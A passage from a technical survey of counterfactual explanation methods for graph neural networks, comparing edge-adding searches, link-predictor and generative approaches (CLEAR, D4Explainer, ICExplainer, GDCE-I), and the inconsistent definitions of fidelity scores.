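$$C \cdot (\text{additions}) + (\text{deletions}) \leq 20$$

The table gives results for Cora. The edit counts are averages over successful counterfactuals.

| Cost of an addition | Flip rate | Additions | Deletions | Plausibility score |
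|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.77 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.61 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 69% | 0.60 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 54% | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 21 | 42% | 0 | 1.78 | 0.62 |

Most explanations need only one or two edits, so how much an addition counts against the budget hardly matters until one addition uses it all. When an addition counts as 15 deletions, the search can still combine one with up to five deletions. At 20, it can make either one addition or up to 20 deletions, and the flip rate drops by 15 percentage points. At 21, it can't add anything, and the rate drops by another 12 points. Additions evidently helped this search, often in combination with deletions.

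The drop in plausibility from 0.71 to 0.62 doesn't establish that an extra citation is more realistic than a missing one. The average number of edits is 1.78 in both cases, but the counterfactuals cover different sets of nodes. Additions can also use well-connected partners, for which the degree penalty is low, while deletions are limited to existing edges.

A simplified model explains why deletions might fail. Suppose that a node's score for its current label is a constant plus a contribution from each neighbour:

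$$s(v) = b + \sum_{u} w_u r_u$$

If every neighbour supports the label, a deletion can only remove support. With $b = 0.1$ and four neighbours that contribute 0.2 each, the score is 0.9, and deleting three of them still leaves 0.3. Adding two neighbours from another class to the original four, each lowering the score by 0.5, would bring it to −0.1 and flip the prediction. However, the model leaves out message normalisation, and with normalisation a deletion can also flip a prediction.

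### XPlore

XPlore, De Sanctis and colleagues' extension of CF-GNNExplainer, can add edges because it stores the graph in the mask. The mask starts as a copy of the adjacency matrix with slight random noise, and the gradient can raise the entry of a missing edge or lower that of an existing one. XPlore adds an edge if doing so lowers the prediction loss steeply enough to outweigh the distance penalty $\beta$. It can also rescale the node features.

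De Sanctis and colleagues tested versions with and without feature changes. The table lists their flip rates. ENZYMES and PROTEINS contain protein structures, and BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood.

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | XPlore, edges only | XPlore, edges and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 10% | 46% | 68% |
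| BBBP | 22% | 39% | 80% |
| ENZYMES | 68% | 77% | 99% |
| PROTEINS | 16% | 17% | 65% |

Additions made a large difference on Tree-Cycles and MUTAG, but on PROTEINS nearly all the improvement came from changing features. In MUTAG, a node's features identify its chemical element, with a 1 for that element and a 0 for each of the others. Rescaling can turn the 1 into 1.3 but leaves each 0 unchanged, so the altered atom is "1.3 carbon", which isn't realistic.

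This version of Tree-Cycles consists of 5,000 separate graphs, each labeled by whether it contains a cycle. According to De Sanctis and colleagues, CF-GNNExplainer changed the model's prediction only on graphs without cycles. Since deleting edges can't create a cycle, the new prediction was wrong every time. Adding any missing edge to a tree creates exactly one cycle, so a single addition can change the true class.

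XPlore made far more than one edit. Its ratio of changes to the size of the original graph was 2.7 on this dataset, or about 75 edits if size counts only edges and 150 if it also counts nodes. On a dataset of graphs with attached houses, which have about 64 nodes and 64 edges each, the ratio was 7.6, or between 490 and 970 edits.

The random noise may be partly responsible. In the main description of the method, an edge exists if its mask entry is at least zero. The entries of missing edges start at zero plus noise, so about half of those edges would be present before the search began. For the house graphs, that would be roughly 976 extra edges. (The appendix describes a different cut-off, at 0.5, which would leave nearly all of them absent.)

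#### Similarity of graph embeddings

De Sanctis and colleagues argue that a counterfactual may differ by many edges and still be similar in meaning. To measure this, they turn the original and the edited graph into lists of numbers, $e$ and $e'$, called embeddings. They then compute the cosine similarity

$$\frac{e \cdot e'}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert e'\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. They average it over ten embedding methods. XPlore generally scored higher than other methods that made a similar number of edits. The similarity isn't part of the loss, so the search doesn't aim for it.

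This also compares the counterfactual with the original graph. A counterfactual that is typical of the other class may well score lower than one that stays close to the original, so high similarity is weak evidence of realism. Plots of one type of embedding for Tree-Cycles are more informative because they also include real graphs from both classes. When the original was a tree, XPlore's counterfactuals often landed among the graphs with cycles, while CF-GNNExplainer's usually stayed among the trees. When the original had cycles, XPlore's counterfactuals sometimes failed to land among the trees.

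The embeddings can also be misleading. In a few cases, the embedding of a counterfactual from CF-GNNExplainer was among those of graphs with cycles, although the counterfactual couldn't have contained a cycle. De Sanctis and colleagues say that their approach reduces the out-of-distribution problem without fully solving it, and that XPlore may produce molecules that break valence rules.

### Additions from a link predictor

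Another way to choose additions is to ask which missing edges look likely. Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026), in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, do this with a link predictor, a model that estimates whether two nodes should share an edge. Their method, DR-CFGNN, has four main steps:

1. A factual explainer selects the subgraph that supports the original prediction, and the method deletes a few edges from it.
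2. The link predictor scores every missing edge.
3. The method adds random combinations of the likeliest edges and keeps the graphs that flip the prediction.
4. It ranks these graphs, preferring few edits and a large drop in the model's confidence in the original label.

The link predictor is trained on graphs with some edges hidden and learns to distinguish those edges from pairs of nodes that have no edge. One version also receives the graph's class, so it can learn which edges are typical of a house or a ring. Users can include known impossible edges among the negative examples, which should make the predictor less likely to propose them.

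The predictor gives the search some information about real graphs, but it scores each edge separately. Adding two edges that are each likely may therefore produce an unlikely graph.

### Comparing the methods

Villia and colleagues compared several methods that can add edges, along with the deletion-only CF² and the brute-force search described earlier. D4Explainer uses diffusion, a technique for generating new examples. RSGG-CE trains one network to produce counterfactuals and another to distinguish them from real graphs. GIST adapts a method for transferring the style of one image to another. GCFExplainer, from the paper on global counterfactuals, searches for a small set of counterfactuals that serve many inputs.

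The experiments used seven graph-classification datasets. BA-3Motifs adds a class of five-node cliques to BA-2Motifs, and BA-4Motifs also adds four-node cliques. In BA-2Motifs-3Classes, a third of the BA-2Motifs graphs have an edge removed from their motif and get their own label. BBBP contains molecules, and Twitter and Graph-SST5 contain sentences labelled by sentiment, with words as nodes. Each table cell gives the flip rate and then the average number of edits in successful counterfactuals.

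| Dataset | Brute force | GCFExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer | RSGG-CE | GIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 100%, 1.0 | 100%, 4.3 | 79%, 5.1 | 88%, 36.7 | 96%, 8.5 | 57%, 29.6 |
| BA-2Motifs-3Classes | 100%, 1.0 | 100%, 1.4 | 49%, 1.8 | 100%, 1.0 | 100%, 8.4 | 73%, 29.9 |
| BA-3Motifs | 100%, 1.3 | 100%, 1.0 | 68%, 12.9 | 100%, 8.4 | 76%, 8.4 | 70%, 31.4 |
| BA-4Motifs | 100%, 1.2 | 100%, 1.0 | 61%, 6.8 | 100%, 5.8 | 100%, 4.3 | 79%, 31.1 |
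| BBBP | 65%, 1.6 | 100%, 16.8 | 22%, 2.1 | 90%, 10.5 | 34%, 4.7 | 38%, 28.0 |
| Twitter | 44%, 1.4 | 100%, 18.3 | 1%, 1.6 | 82%, 8.2 | 38%, 7.9 | 79%, 32.4 |
| Graph-SST5 | 54%, 1.4 | 100%, 17.2 | 6%, 2.2 | 86%, 9.0 | 45%, 8.7 | 80%, 25.7 |

On BBBP, CF² flipped 22 per cent of the predictions with about two edits, and D4Explainer flipped 90 per cent with about ten. The molecules average about 25 bonds, so ten edits is a substantial change. Brute force flipped 65 per cent with fewer than two edits on average, and might have flipped more if it hadn't run out of time on some molecules. It took 43 seconds per molecule, compared with 0.2 seconds per graph on BA-2Motifs. DR-CFGNN, which Villia and colleagues tested separately against the same methods, flipped 81 per cent with three edits.

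GCFExplainer averaged 1.0 edits on BA-3Motifs, while brute force averaged 1.3. This is puzzling, because if a single edit can flip every graph, a search that tries the smallest edits first should find one. Either the brute-force search didn't strictly follow that order, or the two methods count edits differently.

Flip rates also vary between papers. D4Explainer flipped 90 per cent of BBBP predictions here but only 21 per cent in the tests by De Sanctis and colleagues. Each group trained its own networks and chose its own settings, so a flip rate depends on these as well as on the method.

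#### Edits that touch the motif

The next table gives the average share of edits that touched the motif. For DR-CFGNN, it gives the range over four versions of the method.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | BA-2Motifs-3Classes | BA-3Motifs | BA-4Motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GCFExplainer | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| CF² | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| D4Explainer | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
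| RSGG-CE | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| GIST | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| DR-CFGNN | 0.88–0.90 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.87–0.94 |

In a 25-node graph with a five-node motif, 110 of the 300 pairs of nodes include at least one motif node, so random edits would touch the motif about 37 per cent of the time. Random deletions alone would touch it about 24 per cent of the time. RSGG-CE and GIST did no better than chance. An edit can also touch the motif without changing it, since only 10 of the 110 pairs lie entirely inside the motif and the other 100 connect it to the random base.

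BA-2Motifs-3Classes is a useful test because its training data includes broken motifs. Deleting one edge from a ring produces an ordinary member of another class, so a realistic counterfactual of size one exists for every intact ring. Brute-force search flipped every prediction with one edit, but only 24 per cent of its edits touched the motif. The search stops at the first flip, so it may have missed edits to the motif that would also have worked. Even so, training on broken motifs didn't stop the network from responding to irrelevant edits.

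DR-CFGNN has the highest share on every dataset except BA-4Motifs, where CF² is slightly ahead. This is partly because DR-CFGNN deletes edges only from the subgraph that a factual explainer has already selected.

#### Node classification

Villia and colleagues tested fewer methods on node classification. PubMed is a citation network like Cora, with 19,717 papers. The comparison has no D4Explainer results for the citation networks. The cells again show the flip rate and the average number of edits.

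| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 100%, 1.1 | 69%, 22.9 | 53%, 34.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 39%, 1.0 | 35%, 4.7 | 100%, 1.3 |
| Cora | 100%, 2.7 | 4%, 1.2 | – |
| PubMed | 100%, 2.3 | 88%, 6.6 | – |

On Tree-Cycles, being able to add edges seems to have helped a great deal. CF-GNNExplainer's 39 per cent is close to the 41 per cent of nodes that lie on rings, so it may have flipped mainly those nodes. Linking a tree node to any non-neighbour puts it on a cycle, but the cycle is a six-node ring like those in the training data only if the two nodes were five steps apart.

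In one experiment on Cora, CF-GNNExplainer flipped every prediction by deleting an average of only 2.7 edges. In the main comparison in *ATEX-CF*, which allowed at most five edits, it flipped 49 per cent. The low average suggests that the limit doesn't explain much of the difference, so the networks or the search settings probably matter more. Whether counterfactuals on a citation network need added edges therefore depends on the experiment.

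#### How the minimality score counts single edits

Villia and colleagues score minimality as the share of subsets of an explanation's edits that don't flip the prediction. It is unclear whether the complete set of edits counts as a subset, and this changes the score of an explanation with one edit. Such an explanation has two subsets, the empty set, which changes nothing, and the edit itself, which flips the prediction. The score is 0.5 if both count and 1 if the complete set is left out.

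The results seem to mix the two ways of counting. Brute force on BA-2Motifs always needed one edit and scored 1, while CF-GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles also needed one edit but scored 0.5. D4Explainer scored 0.904 on Tree-Cycles with an average of 1.33 edits. If the complete set counted, a method with that average couldn't score above about 0.58. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come from the counting.

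Large explanations can also score well despite containing a useless edit. Suppose an explanation has five edits, of which four are necessary and the fifth does nothing. Of the 31 subsets that exclude at least one edit, only the one with the four necessary edits flips the prediction, so the score is 30/31, or about 0.97.

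## Producing counterfactuals from a learned model of the data

A generative model learns from whole graphs, whereas DR-CFGNN's link predictor scores one missing edge at a time. Researchers train the generative model until it can produce new graphs that resemble the training data, then look for a counterfactual among its outputs. In Guo and colleagues' formal definition, the generator takes the place of $\mathcal{P}$, the optional set of graphs that the domain allows.

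The restriction is usually soft. Most of these generators output a probability for every possible edge, so they could produce any graph, although they produce some very rarely.

### CLEAR

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution, so that a new code drawn from that distribution should decode to something realistic.

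Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CLEAR*, adapted this design to graph classification. Both networks also receive the target label $y^*$, and the decoder outputs new node features and a probability for each edge. Nobody has a collection of correct counterfactuals to train on, so Ma and colleagues replace the reconstruction term with a distance and a prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[d(G, G^{CF}) + \alpha\,\ell(f(G^{CF}), y^*)\big] + D_{KL}\big(Q(Z \mid G, y^*)\,\|\,P(Z \mid y^*)\big)$$

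Here $Z$ is the latent code, $Q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for graph $G$, and $P$ is the bell-shaped distribution for the target label. The first two terms closely resemble those of Wachter and colleagues. The last term measures how far $Q$ is from $P$.

None of these terms compares the counterfactual with real graphs of the target class. The distance term compares it only with the input, and the last term applies to the codes, not to the graphs decoded from them. CLEAR may still learn common patterns, because it uses one decoder for every graph in the training set. But Ma and colleagues list closeness to the data as a goal for future work.

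They were more interested in a different kind of realism, where a change has its usual consequences. In their example, a model rejects a research team's grant application because the team collaborates too little. More collaboration would also improve the team's culture, so a counterfactual should change both, even though culture doesn't affect the decision. To help CLEAR learn such relationships, they gave the encoder an extra observed variable that narrows down the hidden causes behind each graph.

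This requirement conflicts with minimality. The smallest counterfactual would change only the amount of collaboration. Changing the culture too makes the team more believable, but an applicant may conclude that the model takes culture into account. Freiesleben's loan example, in which the applicant's gender is changed unnecessarily, misleads in the same way.

In Community, one of the test datasets, each graph has two groups of ten nodes. The label depends on the average degree in the first group, and when that average rises, the average in the second group should fall. CLEAR's counterfactuals followed this rule 65 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for random edits, which presumably followed it by chance. CLEAR reached the target label for 94 per cent of its counterfactuals and took about 0.01 seconds for each, compared with 25 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer. The comparison used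 only 20 test graphs per dataset.

The edits were substantial. The counterfactuals matched the original graphs on 77 per cent of the entries in the adjacency matrix. If that figure covers each of the 190 pairs of nodes once, CLEAR changed about 44 pairs in graphs that have 45 edges on average. The experiments also provide little evidence about chemistry, although one dataset contains real molecules, because Ma and colleagues replaced its labels with labels computed from an artificial random feature of the atoms.

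### Moving through a latent space

CLEAR trains its autoencoder to produce counterfactuals. Hansen, Pegios and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Counterfactual Explainable AI via Latent Space Traversal*, train theirs only to reproduce graphs and leave the search for later. They encode the input as $z_0$, decode it, and run the classifier on the result. If the label hasn't changed, they move the code a small step towards the target class:

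$$z_{i+1} = z_i - \epsilon\,\nabla\big(-\log p(y^* \mid D(z_i)) + \lambda \lVert z_i \rVert\big)$$

$D$ is the decoder and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The $\lambda$ term keeps the code from growing too large. The search stops when the label flips or after a fixed number of steps, so it may fail to find a counterfactual.

A graph's nodes are numbered arbitrarily, which makes it hard to compare an input with a generated graph. Hansen and colleagues use an autoencoder that keeps the order of the nodes, so that node 5 of the output corresponds to node 5 of the input. The decoder also outputs the type of each bond.

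They compared the method with a simple alternative that considers the real molecules in the training set with the desired true label and returns the one whose code is closest to the input's. The table gives flip rates and average edit distances from the original. Molecules in AIDS are labelled by activity against HIV, and those in NCI1 by activity against cancer.

| Dataset | Latent search: flip rate | Latent search: edit distance | Real molecule: flip rate | Real molecule: edit distance |
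|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 98% | 35.8 | 33% | 18.5 |
| Mutagenicity | 92% | 50.6 | 44% | 28.1 |
| NCI1 | 100% | 53.1 | 58% | 40.5 |

The latent search flipped far more predictions, but its counterfactuals were further from the original than an existing molecule was. An average Mutagenicity molecule has about 61 atoms and bonds in total, so an edit distance of 51 means rebuilding most of it. Some of these edits are probably unrelated to the label, because an autoencoder rarely reproduces its input exactly, even from an unchanged latent code.

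A small step in the latent space can therefore change the graph a lot. A smooth path through the space doesn't guarantee a realistic graph either. Hansen and colleagues warn that if the path crosses the decision boundary far from the codes of any training graphs, the decoded graph may not be reasonable. The penalty on $\lVert z_i \rVert$ helps only partly, because it pulls the code towards the centre of the space, and the nearest real graphs may be elsewhere.

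### D4Explainer's noisy edges

A diffusion model learns to generate data by repairing damage. *D4Explainer* applies this to edges. At each step of the damage, every pair of nodes has a small probability $\beta_i$ of changing state, from joined to unjoined or the reverse. After $t$ steps, a pair differs from its original state with probability $\bar\beta_t$, which follows from

$$1 - 2\bar\beta_t = (1 - 2\beta_1)(1 - 2\beta_2)\cdots(1 - 2\beta_t)$$

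At $\bar\beta_t = 0.5$, none of the original structure remains, but much less noise can seriously damage a sparse graph. In a graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges, $\bar\beta_t = 0.1$ removes 2.5 edges on average and adds 27.5 false ones, so more than half of the edges in the noisy graph are false.

A neural network receives the noisy graph $G_t$, the original node features and the noise level, and outputs the probability of each edge in a repaired graph $\tilde{G}_0$. The training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{dist} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{cf}$, with

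$$\mathcal{L}_{dist} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - 2\bar\beta_t + \frac{1}{T}\right)\log p_\theta(G_0 \mid G_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{cf} = -\mathbb{E}\log\big(1 - f(\tilde{G}_0)[y]\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $f(\tilde{G}_0)[y]$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the original label $y$. The first term rewards the network for restoring the original graph $G_0$, and the second rewards it for changing the prediction. (*D4Explainer* describes the weight in brackets as emphasising heavily damaged graphs, but it does the opposite, falling from about 1 without noise to $1/T$ at maximum noise.)

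Despite its name, the distribution loss $\mathcal{L}_{dist}$ compares the output only with the input graph, so it is also a kind of distance penalty. Unlike an edit count, it penalizes some edge changes more than others. Suppose the network predicts from the noisy graph that an edge is present with probability 0.99. Lowering that probability to 0.5 adds $\log(0.99/0.5) = 0.68$ to the loss, before weighting. If the predicted probability was only 0.6, lowering it to 0.5 adds 0.18. Removing an edge that usually accompanies the surrounding structure in the training data therefore adds more to the loss than removing one that could as easily be absent. The noise matters because without it the network could copy the input.

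To explain a new graph, D4Explainer adds noise to it, runs the network once and samples the edges from the resulting probabilities. Different noise can give different counterfactuals. In some published examples, D4Explainer breaks the original motif, and in others it completes the motif of another class, such as a ring on a tree. Because it samples each edge independently, it shares part of the link predictor's problem. A ring that could plausibly close in two places may close in both or in neither.

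### ICExplainer's inferred prior

Chen and colleagues argue that D4Explainer doesn't always capture varied data well. Their ICExplainer adds an encoder like that of a variational autoencoder. It summarises the original graph in a latent variable $Z$, and the repair network receives $Z$ along with the noisy graph. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{dist} + \mathcal{L}_{inf} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{pred}$$

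$\mathcal{L}_{dist}$ is D4Explainer's restoration loss, except that the network can now use $Z$. $\mathcal{L}_{inf}$ trains the encoder to retain enough information to reconstruct the graph while keeping $Z$ close to a standard distribution. $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ rewards the target label, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. (As printed, $\mathcal{L}_{inf}$ is a quantity to maximise, so the loss presumably uses its negative.)

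Chen and colleagues call $Z$ a semantic prior because it guides the repair, but it describes the graph being explained rather than the domain in general. When noise has destroyed most of the structure, $Z$ still contains information about the original graph, which should bring the output closer to it. This is consistent with the small share of edges that ICExplainer changed in the earlier comparison.

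Raising $\lambda$ should make flips more common. In tests with values from 0.001 to 0.5, it did so on Tree-Cycles, but large values gave worse results on BA-2Motifs. Chen and colleagues suggest that a large $\lambda$ makes ICExplainer change the graph so much that it falls outside the data distribution, where the classifier's predictions become unreliable. That is possible, but unreliable predictions could also make flips easier to find, as they seem to do for searches that only delete edges. Another possible cause is that training uses softened edges, with values between 0 and 1, and a graph that flips the prediction in this form may not flip it once every edge is either present or absent. Chen and colleagues recommend values between 0.005 and 0.1.

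### GDCE-I

CLEAR, D4Explainer and ICExplainer build the classifier's response into the generator's training loss. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) introduces GDCE-I, which instead uses the classifier to label the generator's training data. GDCE-I also works with atom and bond types, so a pair of atoms can have no bond or a single, double, triple or aromatic one.

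The method has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the training graphs and train a diffusion model to generate graphs with a given predicted label. In some training examples, hide the label, so that the model also learns to generate graphs without one.
2. Damage the graph to be explained step by step, and store every intermediate version.
3. Go back through these versions under the original label, and record random numbers that make the model reproduce each one.
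4. Repair a damaged version with the same random numbers but with the target label.
5. Start from a lightly damaged version, and move to more heavily damaged ones until the repaired graph flips the classifier's prediction.

During the repair, GDCE-I strengthens the effect of the label with a guidance scale $s$:

$$p_{guided} = p_{none} + s\,(p_{label} - p_{none})$$

If a bond has a probability of 0.2 without a label and 0.3 with the target label, a scale of 3 raises the probability to 0.5.

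#### Recording and replaying the noise

The third step relies on a way of separating a random choice into a fixed part and a random part. To choose among options with probabilities $p_k$, the model can draw a random number $g_k$ for each option from the Gumbel distribution and take the option with the largest value of

$$\log p_k + g_k$$

This gives exactly the right probabilities. It also allows the model to keep the random numbers and change only the probabilities.

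Suppose that under the original label a bond is present with probability 0.8 and absent with probability 0.2, and that the recorded numbers are 0.3 for "present" and 0.9 for "absent". Adding these to the log-probabilities gives $-0.22 + 0.3 = 0.08$ for "present" and $-1.61 + 0.9 = -0.71$ for "absent". The first total is larger, so the bond is present. If the target label lowers the bond's probability to 0.7, the totals are −0.06 and −0.30, and the bond stays. At 0.6 they are −0.21 and −0.02, and the bond disappears.

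With fresh random numbers, the bond would disappear in 20 per cent of attempts even if the new label had no effect on it. Reusing the recorded numbers means that it disappears only if the new label, or a change elsewhere in the graph, shifts its probability far enough. Replaying with the original label therefore reproduces the original graph exactly, without the incidental edits that an autoencoder tends to make.

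The replay depth, the number of damage steps the model has to repair, limits the size of the change. GDCE-I increases the depth and returns the first flip it finds. Deeper replays made larger edits on average, but the first flip doesn't necessarily have the fewest edits.

#### Testing the recorded noise

Bechtoldt and Bender compared three versions of the method on Mutagenicity, using the same diffusion model and classifier. The first draws fresh random numbers during the repair. The second reuses a fixed set that doesn't reproduce the original graph. The third is GDCE-I itself. The table gives edge edits as a share of the original number of edges.

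| Random numbers | Flip rate | Edge edits | Atoms changed | Median depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 100% | 32.5% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Fixed but unmatched | 99.6% | 40.8% | 9.3% | 36 |
| Recorded (GDCE-I) | 97.0% | 34.3% | 10.8% | 51 |

Recorded noise didn't make the final counterfactuals smaller. Fresh noise changed fewer atoms and slightly fewer edges, though the difference in edges is within the variation between runs. The share of attempts that produced both a flip and a valid molecule was similar, at 80 per cent with fresh noise and 82 per cent with recorded noise.

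At any given depth, the recorded noise led to smaller edits. But it keeps the graph so close to the original that GDCE-I has to go almost five times as deep to flip the prediction, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The version with fresh noise also makes a new random attempt at each depth, so it has more chances to flip the prediction early. Most of the method's success on this dataset therefore seems to come from the diffusion model and the depth search, not from recording the noise (the inversion that the "I" in GDCE-I stands for).

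A second experiment varied the guidance scale. The chemistry program RDKit checked which of the counterfactuals were valid molecules.

| Guidance scale | Flip rate | Edge edits | Valid molecules among flips | Median depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 39.4% | 85.2% | 86 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 34.3% | 84.1% | 51 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 27.4% | 77.6% | 25 |

Stronger guidance made the edits smaller, but fewer of the molecules were valid. So minimality and plausibility still conflict even when every edit comes from a model of the data. Bechtoldt and Bender chose a guidance scale of 3 as a compromise. An average molecule has about 31 bonds, so at that scale GDCE-I still makes roughly ten edge edits, besides changing about three atoms.

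### What the generator can't produce

All these methods treat a graph as realistic if the generator has learned to produce it, which may not match what the domain allows. At a scale of 3, about 16 per cent of GDCE-I's flips were invalid molecules, although nearly 98 per cent of the molecules in the prepared dataset pass the same check. The diffusion model has learned to produce molecules that usually, but not always, obey valence rules.

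A generator can also exclude graphs that are possible. Bechtoldt and Bender removed 36 molecules containing phosphorus from the Benzene dataset because the element was so rare, so their generator can't produce a molecule with phosphorus. For the Twitter dataset, they reduced the vocabulary from 1,323 words to 238 to fit the model into memory.

Small datasets make this worse. A generator trained on MUTAG's 188 nitro compounds has no examples of a molecule without a nitro group, so it should rarely remove the group altogether, although chemists know countless molecules without one. If the classifier relied on the mere presence of a nitro group, these counterfactuals would be unlikely to reveal it. (The classifier has no such examples either, so its prediction for a molecule without the group would be hard to interpret.)

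Larger collections don't help if the generator can't represent the relevant change. CLEAR, D4Explainer and ICExplainer treat an edge as present or absent, so they can't change a double bond to a single one or give an added edge a bond type. D4Explainer also leaves the atoms unchanged. This rules out some of the simplest chemical edits. On Benzene, 75 per cent of GDCE-I's flips didn't add or delete any edges. In one published example, it replaces a carbon atom in the ring with nitrogen, which leaves the ring intact but no longer benzene.

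Unlike searches such as CF-GNNExplainer, these methods require training. Once trained, D4Explainer needs about 0.03 seconds to explain a Mutagenicity molecule, compared with 2.7 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer. If training took an hour, D4Explainer would have to explain more than 1,300 molecules before it saved any time. Doubling the number of nodes in a graph multiplies its computation by about eight. A new classifier normally requires a new generator, because the generator's training uses the classifier's outputs. The autoencoder of Hansen and colleagues is an exception, since it works with any differentiable classifier for the same data.

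A generator may help even on synthetic graphs with planted motifs, though Bechtoldt and Bender expect no benefit there because these graphs follow few rules. In BA-2Motifs the random base is nearly unconstrained, but every training graph contains an intact ring or house. A good generator should therefore favor turning a ring into a house over breaking the ring, which an edit count can't do.

### The generator's influence on the explanation

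Altmeyer, Farmanbar and van Deursen (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, object to the whole approach because a separate generator, instead of the classifier, learns what realistic inputs look like. The explanations may therefore look plausible to people without describing the classifier's behaviour faithfully. If a classifier has learned a distorted representation of a class, a well-trained generator can hide this by producing sensible examples.

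In experiments with ICExplainer, Chen and colleagues changed the encoder that produces $Z$ from a graph convolutional network to a graph attention network. On BA-2Motifs the flip rate fell only from 94 to 93 per cent, but the share of modified edges rose from 11 to 23 per cent. Changing the encoder, which is part of the generator and not the classifier, therefore more than doubled the size of the explanations.

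GDCE-I is more closely tied to the classifier because it learns from the classifier's predictions. But from them it learns which structures accompany a label, not which ones the classifier uses. Suppose nearly all molecules with a nitro group also contain chlorine, few other molecules do, and the classifier responds only to the nitro group. The generator will learn that molecules labeled non-mutagenic seldom contain either. When it produces a non-mutagenic version of a molecule that has both, it may remove both, and the chlorine will look like part of the reason for the original prediction. The depth search may stop before the chlorine disappears, but it isn't guaranteed to.

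This makes one of the more impressive results for GDCE-I harder to interpret. Bechtoldt and Bender selected 116 molecules that had a nitro group attached to a benzene ring and were classified as mutagenic. GDCE-I flipped the prediction for 115 of them, and 93 per cent of the counterfactuals altered this structure, for example by moving the nitro group away from the ring. They take this as evidence that the method finds the features the classifier relies on. However, the classifier labels about 95 per cent of molecules with this structure as mutagenic. A generator that learned only this association would also alter the structure, even if the classifier relied on something that usually occurs with it. The flips confirm that each complete set of edits changes the prediction, but not that the edits to the nitro group were responsible.

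Altmeyer and colleagues propose taking the standard of realism from the classifier. Their method uses the classifier's scores to estimate which inputs are typical of a class, and accounts for the classifier's uncertainty. The counterfactuals are "only as plausible as the model permits", so a classifier that has learned a class badly should produce visibly strange examples of it. This suits someone checking a model for faults, but a chemist looking for a compound to make would still need a standard of realism independent of the classifier.

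A user can also test a generated counterfactual by reversing its edits one at a time, much as ATEX-CF does at the end of its search. In the example above, restoring the chlorine would not change the new prediction, so removing it was unnecessary. Restoring it would make the explanation smaller, but the molecule would then contain chlorine and no nitro group. That combination is rare in the training data, so the user would have less reason to trust the classifier's prediction.

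## Fidelity scores that remove edges

Researchers often test an explanation by removing the edges it names and measuring how much the prediction changes. They usually call the result fidelity. Let $S$ be the subgraph offered as the explanation for a graph $G$, and let $p(\cdot)$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define the two standard scores as

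$$Fid_+ = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(G - S)\big], \qquad Fid_- = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(S)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test graphs and $G - S$ is the graph without the explanation's edges. A good explanation should have a high Fid+, because the prediction suffers without it, and a low Fid−, because the explanation is enough on its own. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for the whole graph, 0.30 without the explanation and 0.90 for the explanation alone. Fid+ is then 0.65 and Fid− is 0.05. Many papers also report the difference between them, here 0.60.

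CF² searches for subgraphs that meet both conditions, whereas a counterfactual search that only deletes edges targets just one. If $S$ is the set of deleted edges and Fid+ is computed from changed labels rather than probabilities, Fid+ equals the flip rate. A high Fid+ is therefore not independent evidence for such a counterfactual, because the search chose the edges to change the label. Fid− is even less suitable because it gives the network only $S$, and if $S$ is a single edge of a ring, the network has almost nothing to classify.

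### Conflicting definitions

A high fidelity score can be good or bad, depending on how a paper defines fidelity. The CF-GNNExplainer paper defines it as the share of nodes whose prediction stays the same after the deletions, so a lower score is better. Some later papers on counterfactuals use the word for the size of the change in the prediction, which makes a higher score better.

Papers that use the same symbols can also measure different quantities. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) counts how many predicted labels change, whereas the formulas above measure the probability of the correct label. The "faithfulness" score of Amara and colleagues subtracts the change from 1, which reverses the scale.

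| Source | Score | What the network receives | Quantity | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucic and colleagues | Fidelity | Graph without the deleted edges | Share of labels unchanged | Low |
| Zheng and colleagues | Fid+ | Graph without the explanation | Fall in the correct label's probability | High |
| Zheng and colleagues | Fid− | Explanation alone | Fall in the correct label's probability | Low |
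| *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* | Fidelity− | Explanation alone | Share of labels changed | Low |
| Amara and colleagues | Faithfulness | Explanation alone | 1 minus the absolute change in the correct label's probability | High |

Suppose an explanation on its own raises the probability of the correct label from 0.70 to 0.95. Because of the absolute value in the last row, Amara and colleagues' score penalises this explanation as much as one that lowers the probability to 0.45. Its Fid− is −0.25, which counts as better than the 0 for an explanation that preserves the prediction exactly.

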